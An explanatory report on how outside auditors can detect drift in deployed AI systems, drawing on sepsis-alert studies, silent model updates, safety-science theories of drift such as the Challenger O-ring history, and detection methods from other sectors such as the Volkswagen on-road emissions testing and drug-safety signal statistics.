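# Early Signs of Drift in Deployed AI Systems That External Auditors Can Observe

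## What counts as drift, and what can an outsider see?

Drift is any change over time in how a deployed AI system behaves or performs, including intended changes and improvements. A developer can look for it in internal logs, test results, source code and change histories. An external auditor, meaning a regulator, researcher or independent assessor who works without those records, has to infer it from the system's outputs, the provider's publications, and whatever users and buyers happen to write down.

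The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in American hospitals, shows how drift happens. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released it in 2018. The model uses each patient's hospital record to compute a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening disorder in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment lowers the risk of death, so the model raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

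In 2022 Epic released a second version of the product with a different algorithm, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) scored 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems with both versions. Their main measure was the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the health systems, and the new version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

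The University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The patients had already changed by then. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but the model raised 43% more alerts a day (1,363, up from 953).

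Adaptive change occurs when users, operators or opponents respond to a system in ways that alter its risk, even if the system itself stays the same. For example, a hospital may silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which changes what nurses see but not the algorithm. Clinicians may also respond to alerts by ordering tests and antibiotics sooner. Wong and colleagues raise this as a problem for their own 2026 figures, because they counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts both orders can help create the case it appears to have predicted. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the switch and all four health systems had already used alerts from the old version.

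### When the inputs change and when the right answer changes

Statisticians divide changes in a system's surroundings into two main kinds, covariate shift and concept drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(*x*), the mix of inputs *x*, while p(*y*|*x*), the relation of correct answers *y* to inputs, stays fixed. In concept drift, p(*y*|*x*) changes and p(*x*) stays fixed.

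*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which gives the view of an expert group hosted by the British medicines regulator, describes a case of covariate shift in breast screening. An AI system recalled three times as many women for further examination after a software update to the mammography machine altered its images, although the AI itself had not changed. For concept drift, the paper points to revised diagnostic criteria. If a new guideline lowers the blood-sugar level that counts as diabetes, some results that used to count as healthy now count as diabetic, and a model that still uses the old threshold will misclassify them. Similarly, a chatbot may name the wrong prime minister if the office has changed hands since it was trained.

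Real events often combine covariate shift and concept drift. The pandemic filled wards with sicker patients, which is covariate shift. It may also have caused concept drift by changing what a fever and fast breathing implied, since many hospital routines for sepsis assume a bacterial infection. An auditor can't tell the two apart from a count of alerts. Dolin and colleagues' test for concept drift assumes a stable mix of inputs, and they concede that this assumption often fails in practice.

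### The layers of a deployed system

Changes by the provider need a different division, and it matters most for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish three layers:

- **The model.** The provider can retrain the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), store them at lower precision to save money, or train a new model to imitate the old one.
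- **The system around the model.** This includes the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the filters that block some requests or answers, the documents and tools that the model can consult, the computing budget for each answer, and the routing that decides which model receives a query.
- **The product surface.** A chatbot app and the programming interface (API) that other companies build on may behave differently under one product name, and a provider can swap models in the middle of a session.

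In the sepsis case, the new algorithm belongs to the first layer, the alert threshold to the second and the message on a nurse's screen to the third. An outsider sees their combined effect. If a chatbot starts refusing a question it used to answer, the cause could be retrained weights, a stricter filter or a new line in its instructions, and the refusal may look the same in each case. Abraham and Bucknall note that governance rules mostly address the model, while many changes happen in the system around it. A silent update is a change at any layer that affects users and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date.

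### What is open to an outsider

Six sources of evidence remain when the developer's records are closed, and each suits some kinds of drift better than others.

| Source | Drift that it can show | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents: release notes, safety reports, policies | Changes that the provider announces, chiefly new models | Silent updates; changes in the surroundings |
| Black-box testing: sending inputs and studying only what comes back | Provider changes at any layer, if they alter the answers to the test questions | Which layer changed; what real users now ask; how they use the answers |
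| Users' own logs | Provider changes as they affect real work; changes in users' own habits | No fixed set of questions, so the two are hard to separate |
| Records of deployers and third parties, such as hospitals or insurers | Shifts in inputs, outcomes and staff behaviour | Conditions differ between sites; owners may refuse access |
| Incident reports | Failures that somebody noticed and reported, whatever their origin | How often the system fails; failures that nobody recognised |
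| Direct observation of a system that acts in public, such as a driverless car | Changes in behaviour under real conditions | Causes; anything that happens out of sight |

Companies publish plenty of documents about their models, but these are hard to connect to the product. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Eight kept public release notes, but fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system now answering queries is the one behind those results. One rater did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so individual scores could be slightly off. The finding that no company offered such confirmation is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. In their clearest example,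 the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Black-box testing doesn't rely on the documents. The auditor usually uses a test panel, which is a fixed set of questions put repeatedly to the same system. Because the questions stay the same, the auditor can attribute a changed answer to the provider's side once random variation has been ruled out. The fixed inputs also mean that the panel can't detect covariate shift, and it detects concept drift only if someone keeps the answer key up to date. In Abraham and Bucknall's reading, six of the nine companies also have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it.

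The best evidence of changes in a system's surroundings tends to come from the places where it runs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. Researchers first ran the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where its output did not affect care. Only the live phase revealed a shift in the data that required a new decision threshold. Hospital records can also be used to check a vendor's claims. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations of several Epic models and found lower and far more variable performance than Epic had reported. The models may have performed below Epic's figures from their first day in those hospitals,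 so the gap does not by itself show drift.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

An auditor who reports drift may be claiming that something changed, that the system got worse, that it became dangerous, or that the cause is known. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Dolin and colleagues put the first two into separate statistical tests. The test for change asks whether the data at a later time come from the same distribution as the data at an earlier time. The test for deterioration asks whether performance *M* has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that someone chose in advance:

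*M*(earlier) − *M*(later) > τ

An auditor can look for covariate shift using inputs alone. Measuring a model's accuracy requires the correct answers, which arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never arrive. A hospital knows within minutes how many alerts its model raised, but it may take days and a review of patients' charts to learn which were right.

The pandemic count of alerts therefore supports only the first claim. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy in 2021, and the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, reports accuracy over time for stand-ins for commercial sepsis models, trained on a public hospital dataset. The AUROC of one stand-in, which used the same kinds of input as Epic's model, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, close to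 guessing. This is evidence that the stand-in deteriorated, but Epic's own model may have aged better or worse.

Whether a system got worse can also depend on the measure. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one hospital, the AUROC stayed much the same over the years, so an auditor who saw only that figure would have reported no change. But alerts and false alarms gradually increased, probably because staff were recording more observations per patient.

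To show that drift is dangerous, an auditor must also link errors to injuries. The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 visits but was not designed to measure effects on mortality. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that a fall in accuracy does not identify concept drift, because a change in the mix of patients or the rate of disease can produce the same fall. They suggest judging the risk from drift by its speed, size, cause and impact, so an auditor who cannot find the cause cannot fully assess the risk. In the mammography case, investigators could trace the extra recalls to a software update with a known date, but few outsiders will be able to trace a cause this way.

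### Early and late indicators

An early indicator is a measurable sign that tends to change before serious harm occurs, while a late indicator changes once the harm has happened or someone has written about it. Early indicators give auditors more time to act, but they also produce more false alarms, which are signals that appear when nothing relevant has changed.

The weekly figures from the 24 hospitals show a trade-off between early warning and firm evidence. In the second week after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11%, but the number of alerts fell slightly, from 921 a day to 911. The share rose because the hospitals had begun to empty. The number of alerts then rose to 1,042 a day in the third week and 1,363 in the fourth. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. If Michigan followed the average,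 an auditor tracking the share could have had a signal (a movement large enough to justify investigation) at least a week before the pause, though cancelled operations alone could have produced that rise. Tracking the number of alerts would have given firmer evidence but a longer detection delay (the time between the start of a change and the signal).

Incident records usually appear late. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, has an entry on Epic's sepsis models that includes Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). The article, published three years after the model's release, covers a study of roughly 38,500 hospitalisations. It documents poor performance but gives no earlier baseline, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the model had declined.

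### What NIST found lacking

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with federal agencies, companies and researchers. It sorts the results into six categories of monitoring: functionality (whether a system still works as intended), operations (whether the service runs consistently), human factors (how people interact with it), security (whether it withstands attack and misuse), compliance (whether it follows the rules) and large-scale impacts (how it affects society at large).

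Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as a barrier under functionality. They also list the lack of established baselines and thresholds and the lack of reliable sets of correct answers to test against, which help explain why drift is hard to detect. The passage on drift is thin. It draws on the paper by Dolin and colleagues and on questions from participants, such as how to tell when a model has become stale, so it shows that practitioners share the difficulty but doesn't measure it. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. One participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way people change their behaviour as they use these systems.

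Participants' complaints about information sharing were more concrete. They said that much of the relevant information is proprietary, that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The report leaves open how to enable continuing tests by third parties. One participant described third-party evaluations as "often one-off events", and a single measurement cannot show change over time.

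## What does drift look like before an accident?

Many researchers who study industrial accidents have concluded that organisations with competent staff and written safety rules still have disasters because they drift towards them for years, in small steps that each seem reasonable. If these researchers are right, an auditor could notice the drift before anyone is hurt. They developed their theories by studying ships, chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft, and focused mostly on the people who run a technology. For AI, the theories therefore apply best to the companies that maintain a system and the hospitals or agencies that use it.

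### Pressure towards an unseen boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move work towards the safety boundary. Because local conditions vary from day to day, people keep trying small changes, which gives them many chances to find ones that save money or effort.

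People can usually tell when they are running out of money or energy. It is harder to tell when they are close to an accident, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. If someone skips one layer, the others still prevent an accident, and nothing visible happens. How close one department is to an accident then depends on which defences other departments have already weakened.

Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment, trucks carried excess loads and the company let too many passengers on board, all of which made the ship less stable. Operations managers had also transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and pressed the crew to hurry. Each decision saved time or money for the people who made it, and none of them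 could see how the decisions combined.

In Rasmussen's model, a safety campaign counters the pressure for efficiency only while the campaign lasts, and a wider safety margin tends to disappear as people adapt to it. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. The model also implies that an external auditor can tell from budget cuts and rising workloads which way an organisation is being pushed, but not how far it still is from the boundary.

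### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Its two booster rockets were made of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. The rings in one joint failed to hold back the hot gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) reconstructed how NASA and Thiokol, which built the boosters, had dealt with the joint since the 1970s. Neither had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

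The first warning came in 1977, before any shuttle had flown. Engineers pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times its working pressure. They expected the joint to close more tightly, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems and scheduled no tests to check. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted further memos in 1978 and 1979 for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either.

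Damage in flight followed in November 1981, when gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring on the second mission. It was the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol later attributed the damage to small holes in the putty shielding the ring, because such holes could focus the gas into a jet.

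NASA then reclassified the joint. The agency put a component in category 1 if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and in category 1R if a backup would have to fail too. The joint had been 1R since 1980. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the booster reached 40% of its maximum expected pressure, and moved the joint to category 1. The shuttle programme's rules required a backup, so the joint now needed a waiver. NASA approved one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

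In February 1984 gas damaged two more primary rings. By then Thiokol had calculated that a jet could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, a demonstrated margin of 0.005 inches. The problem report concluded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", and the top-level review approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. More importantly, the original design had allowed no erosion, and the new limit came only after the first damage.

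One safety check may have made the joint problems worse. NASA tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, and it raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol came to suspect that the air blew holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights had trouble in a joint between segments, but after the higher pressure became standard, more than half of flights did.

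In July 1985, after a backup ring had also eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches. That month the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president about the seals in a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces. The shuttle kept flying, and four of the five missions between August 1985 and mid-January 1986 came back with O-ring damage. The joint temperature on the morning of Challenger's last launch was 31°F (about −1°C), while the lowest on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C).

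### Why the rules did not stop it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). An organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety standard as acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. At NASA, engineers repeatedly found damage, recorded it, analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttle flew. They then compared new damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

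The Commission's report on the Challenger accident described managers who broke rules under schedule pressure, and Vaughan expected to find misconduct too. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls choosing the three most controversial alleged violations for close study and finding that all three complied with NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from mistake rather than misconduct, although the Commission had found that NASA played down problems with the booster joints in briefings and reports. An auditor who looked only for broken rules would have passed many of these decisions. The 1983 waiver, for example, was a formal procedure with signatures.

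In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons why the warnings did not alarm the people who received them. Some warnings were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. The rest became routine, and frequent damage started to look like normal operation.

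NASA's review boards relied on analyses by the project teams whose work they were reviewing. An external safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and heard little about problems that NASA's engineers did not consider serious. Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, after years of accepting that insulating foam broke off during launch and hit the vehicle. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident, found much the same pattern.

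### Local habits and lost reserves

Drift can also occur without a central decision to accept a risk. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. He attributed the accident to practical drift, in which each unit gradually replaces the written procedure with a local practice that suits its daily work. These practices may work well for years while the units operate separately. They fail when the units suddenly have to coordinate and each assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

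Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends the argument to whole industries. Competition and scarce resources lead to small concessions, and the regulators meant to catch them may adapt in the same direction. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a poorly lubricated part of the tail wore out. The airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications several times, each time by a small amount relative to the previous interval.

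David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with surprises, focuses more on how much spare capacity an organisation has left. He argues that organisations turn each improvement into more output or a faster pace, so the system is soon stretched to its limit again. A stretched system may meet all its targets on ordinary days, but the loss of spare capacity shows when recovering from something unexpected takes longer or needs more people than it used to.

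Erik Hollnagel, another founder of the field, says a resilient organisation must be able to respond to disturbances, monitor what could soon become a problem, learn from experience, and anticipate changes further ahead. NASA monitored its O-rings after most flights, but it learned the wrong lesson from the shuttles' safe returns. An auditor can turn Hollnagel's list into questions, such as how quickly an organisation responds to a fault and whether it changes anything afterwards. But the list gives no thresholds, so an auditor can't use it to decide whether a response is too slow.

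### Writing down what safety depends on

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes a more specific method, which is to write down the many assumptions engineers rely on when they call a system safe and watch for each one failing. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. Collecting more data is no substitute for this. Before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month, and by Leveson's account none of them helped predict the accident.

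Her main example is TCAS, the device that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. If air traffic grows denser than that, the calculations need redoing, even if every device works as designed.

Other assumptions concern people. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Designers had assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, if it contradicted a controller, and that airlines would train them to do so. But only one controller had been working at night for some time, and one airline's training had long failed to teach pilots to follow TCAS over a controller. Nobody had checked whether pilots obeyed TCAS. An inspector could have discovered the staffing and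 training problems before the collision.

Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, not how likely it is to fail, because likelihood estimates for new technology are often badly wrong. Boeing assumed its 787 would have one battery event per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours.

#### An example: sorting patients by urgency

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI system to assign each arriving patient one of five urgency levels, which a nurse then confirms or changes. Leveson's method starts with the loss to prevent, which here is a patient dying or suffering lasting harm while waiting. The hazard that leads to this loss is an urgent patient waiting too long. The next step is to list everyone and everything that controls the wait: the AI system, the nurse, the manager who sets staffing levels, and the vendor that updates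 the software.

For each of these, the analyst considers four ways control can go wrong. A necessary action may not happen, as when the system returns no level for an incomplete record. An action may be unsafe, as when the system returns a level that is too low. It may come at the wrong time, such as after the patient has been sent to the waiting room. Or it may end too soon, as when a nurse stops checking on someone whose condition is getting worse. The analyst then asks what normally prevents each failure, and the answers are the assumptions. Leveson wants each indicator to have a method of checking, a time for the check and an action agreed in advance. The entries below are illustrative.

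| Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients resemble those on whom the hospital tested the system | Compare ages and main complaints with the original test group | Monthly | Test the system again on recent patients |
| The system rarely gives urgent patients a low level | Count low-level patients who enter intensive care within a day | Weekly | Nurses assign levels without the system until a review finds the cause |
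| Nurses judge each case for themselves | Have a second nurse, who has not seen the system's level, assess a sample of patients | Monthly | Hide the system's level until the nurse has entered one |
| Nurses reassess patients who are still waiting | Calculate the share of scheduled reassessments done on time | Every shift | Call in more staff or divert ambulances |
| The hospital is running the version it tested | Run a test panel of invented cases and compare the levels | Weekly | Restore the old version or test the new one |

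The second nurse is needed because counting how often nurches change the system's levels doesn't show why that rate falls. If nurses changed 8% of the levels in the system's first month and 2% a year later, the system may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking. If a second nurse working independently still disagrees with 8% of the levels, the nurses have probably stopped checking.

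An outside auditor could do all five checks without the developer's records, but would need the hospital's cooperation for most of them. Some changes can be foreseen. If the hospital plans to open a children's ward, it can decide now to retest the system before the first child arrives. Leveson calls such a planned trigger a signpost.

Researchers applied a version of the method to a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, only six of which staff were already using. The plant adopted 14 of the signs in its safety system. This suggests that the method identifies signs that experienced operators consider worth watching, but it doesn't show that the signs would predict an accident.

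### Six signs to look for

The theories and cases suggest six signs of drift. An outsider could measure some of them much more easily than others.

- **Shrinking margins.** The distance between normal operation and a known limit gets smaller, as with the 0.005 inches left on the O-rings. An outsider can measure this if both the limit and the current value are available, for instance a hospital's waiting times and its published maximum.
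- **Repeated exceptions.** Waivers become a normal way to keep operating. An outsider can count them if the organisation must file them with a regulator or publish them, but informal exceptions leave little trace.
- **Thresholds redefined after being reached.** At the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, managers turned off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. A gas leak there in 1984 became one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Outsiders can detect such a change by comparing dated versions of a public standard, provided that they also know when the old limit was reached.
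- **Practice departing from written procedure.** Measuring this requires observing the work or obtaining records from the place where it happens. The procedure alone is not enough.
- **Near misses without correction.** An audit at Bhopal had identified most of the faulty practices two years before the disaster, and a smaller accident had killed one person the year before. An outsider can look for repeated incidents with the same cause, although incidents that nobody reports will be missing.
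- **Slower recovery.** The time needed to return to normal after a disturbance increases. Outsiders can time interruptions to a public service, but they can rarely see how many extra staff it took to restore it.

Redefined thresholds are probably the most useful sign for someone without inside access, because a change between two dated documents is hard to dispute. Whether such documents reveal lowered standards at AI developers is a separate question.

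### Could anyone have known at the time?

The main objection to all these theories is that drift is easy to see in hindsight. An investigator who knows which seal failed can pick its history out of thousands of other problems. Leveson acknowledges that warning signs often look like noise until after the accident. Vaughan points out that many shuttle parts had anomalies on every mission, and that NASA stopped flights to repair faults it recognised as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct.

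The O-rings show how hard it would have been to judge when to raise the alarm. The design allowed no damage, so an auditor who treated any damage as a signal would have raised the alarm in November 1981. The shuttle then completed 22 more missions safely, and after the first dozen few people would still have taken the alarm seriously. An auditor who waited until NASA wrote erosion into its reasons for flying would have had a signal in March 1984, with 14 safe flights still to come. Erosion of a backup ring was stronger evidence, but by July 1985 only about half a year remained before the accident. An alarm would have been correct at each of these dates because the joint was dangerous, but for years the flight record seemed to contradict it.

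Successful adaptation can also look like drift. Rasmussen observes that workers almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can stage a strike by following them exactly. Even nuclear power operators modify their instructions, often for good reasons. A gap between practice and procedure is therefore weak evidence of drift on its own. So is a threshold that an organisation raises because new tests have shown the old one to be needlessly strict.

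Rasmussen supports his claim about migration with the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and Leveson's examples also come largely from accidents. We can't tell from accident reports alone how well the signs predict disaster, because the reports leave out organisations that showed the same signs and had no accident.

Resilience engineers accept much of this. Hollnagel argues that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, so an adjustment is not wrong merely because an accident followed it. Dekker likewise asks investigators to work out why each decision made sense to the people involved. Resilience engineers therefore study ordinary work while it is going well and ask whether the organisation could still handle a surprise. *Developing Leading Safety Indicators using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* applies this approach to the transfer of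 hazardous materials between road tankers and storage tanks. It derives indicators from a model of how the steps affect one another, so people can learn what to watch before an accident happens.

This is a good answer to the charge that drift theorists only explain the past, but it doesn't show how often the signs give false alarms. Leveson's written assumptions help, because an auditor who records the indicator and its limit beforehand can't choose them to fit the outcome. She also recommends a review after any serious incident that the indicators failed to predict. An auditor would also need to record every indicator that moved without an accident following, and to keep that record long enough that 22 safe flights would not be taken as proof of a false alarm.

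## How do other sectors detect drift without the maker's records?

Outsiders have found serious faults in cars, medicines and artificial hips without using the manufacturer's records. They have also missed faults when the indicators they were watching looked normal. Most of the products below did not change after sale the way an AI system can, but they behaved differently in use than their approval tests had suggested. An outsider looking for drift has to find the same kind of gap between test results and behavior in use.

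### Diesel cars on the road

European researchers had found that, when driven on the road, diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. In 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, decided to test diesel cars sold in the United States, and it hired West Virginia University to do the tests. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved, the council wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

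For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues rented two cars, got a third from a private owner, and put a portable exhaust analyser in each. They drove five routes in California: a motorway, three city circuits and a mountain road. Their report calls the cars A, B and C, but Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

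The American limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the five routes, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit. Both Volkswagens easily passed the standard test on rollers at the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre.

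Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent explanations. All three cars had fairly low mileage and no fault codes, and the team had checked the portable analyser against laboratory instruments. The road tests started with warm engines, which usually emit less than cold ones. One Volkswagen emitted 19% to 90% more while its particle filter was cleaning itself, far too little to explain a factor of 15. The other Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, yet met the limit on flat stretches in cruise control. The researchers did not identify the cause, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars.

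*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that American carmakers had to test cars again after production, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) itself tested a few dozen vehicles a year. Neither programme found anything wrong, because Volkswagen's software recognised the standard test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure, and fully turned on the emission controls only during that test. Repeating the same kind of test would therefore not have revealed the problem.

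The road tests ran from March to May 2013, and the university submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen at first told regulators that the cause was a software problem, and it announced a voluntary recall that December. On 3 September 2015, it admitted to using a defeat device, a part or program that disables emission controls. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says the admission came after the EPA and CARB had demanded an explanation. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, 28 months after the road tests ended and 16 months after the report. The earliest affected cars were from the 2009 model year, so affected cars had been on sale for about four years before the university tested any.

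The measurements justified an investigation but not an accusation. ICCT (2014) included the American results in a wider comparison of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 6,400 km. Other makers' cars also exceeded the limits on the road, as Yacobucci notes, but as of September 2015 regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using a defeat device. CARB (2015) responded to the scandal by screening Volkswagen's larger diesel engines with new tests as well as the standard cycles.

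### Counting reports about medicines

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient tells a central office about a suspected side effect. The person reporting doesn't have to prove that the drug caused it. The office usually doesn't know how many people took the drug, so it can't calculate how often the side effect occurs, but it can check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

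The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which the British medicines regulator uses. It starts from four counts. In this invented example, the regulator has 200 reports about one drug and 20,000 about all others:

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 200 | *d* = 19,800 | 20,000 |

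PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (20/200) / (200/20,000) = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

The reaction accounts for 10% of the reports about the invented drug and 1% of the reports about other drugs, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 10. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses common conditions for a signal: a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 (a check that the difference is larger than chance would usually produce), and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The invented drug meets all four conditions, with a confidence interval of about 6.5 to 15.5.

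*Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that such ratios can neither estimate the real risk nor prove a cause, so a PRR of 10 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk by ten. Changes in reporting habits alone can raise or lower the ratio. If a newspaper story about the reaction prompts 20 more people to report old cases, the drug has 40 such reports out of 220, and the PRR jumps to about 18 although nobody else has fallen ill. If publicity about a different side effect instead brings in 200 reports of that effect, the original reaction falls to 20 out of 400 reports, and its PRR halves to 5.

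If twice as many people take the drug and they report everything at the same rate as before, *a* and *b* both double and the PRR stays at 10. An outsider can therefore compare products without sales figures, provided someone collects reports about all of them in the same way.

### Why rofecoxib took five years

Spontaneous reports work best for reactions that are rare and strange enough for a doctor to suspect the drug. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks, but these are common among older patients with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to connect them to the drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* lists common events as a known weakness of spontaneous reporting and cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

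Rofecoxib went on sale in May 1999. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* describes a clinical trial, submitted to the American regulator in June 2000, that found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not rule out that naproxen protected the heart, and many researchers explained the difference that way. The label gained a warning in April 2002. In September 2004 a second, placebo-controlled trial clearly showed the harm, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. More than 80 million people had taken it. A study reported in Mayor (2005), *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease*, estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

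Health insurers' records could have helped, because they contain both prescriptions and hospital stays whether or not anyone suspects a link. Brown and colleagues tested this idea in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) by analysing old data from nine American health plans as if it were arriving month by month. They used a sequential test, which lets an analyst check accumulating data repeatedly without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. They chose five pairs of drugs and side effects with a known link, and two pairs with no known link as controls.

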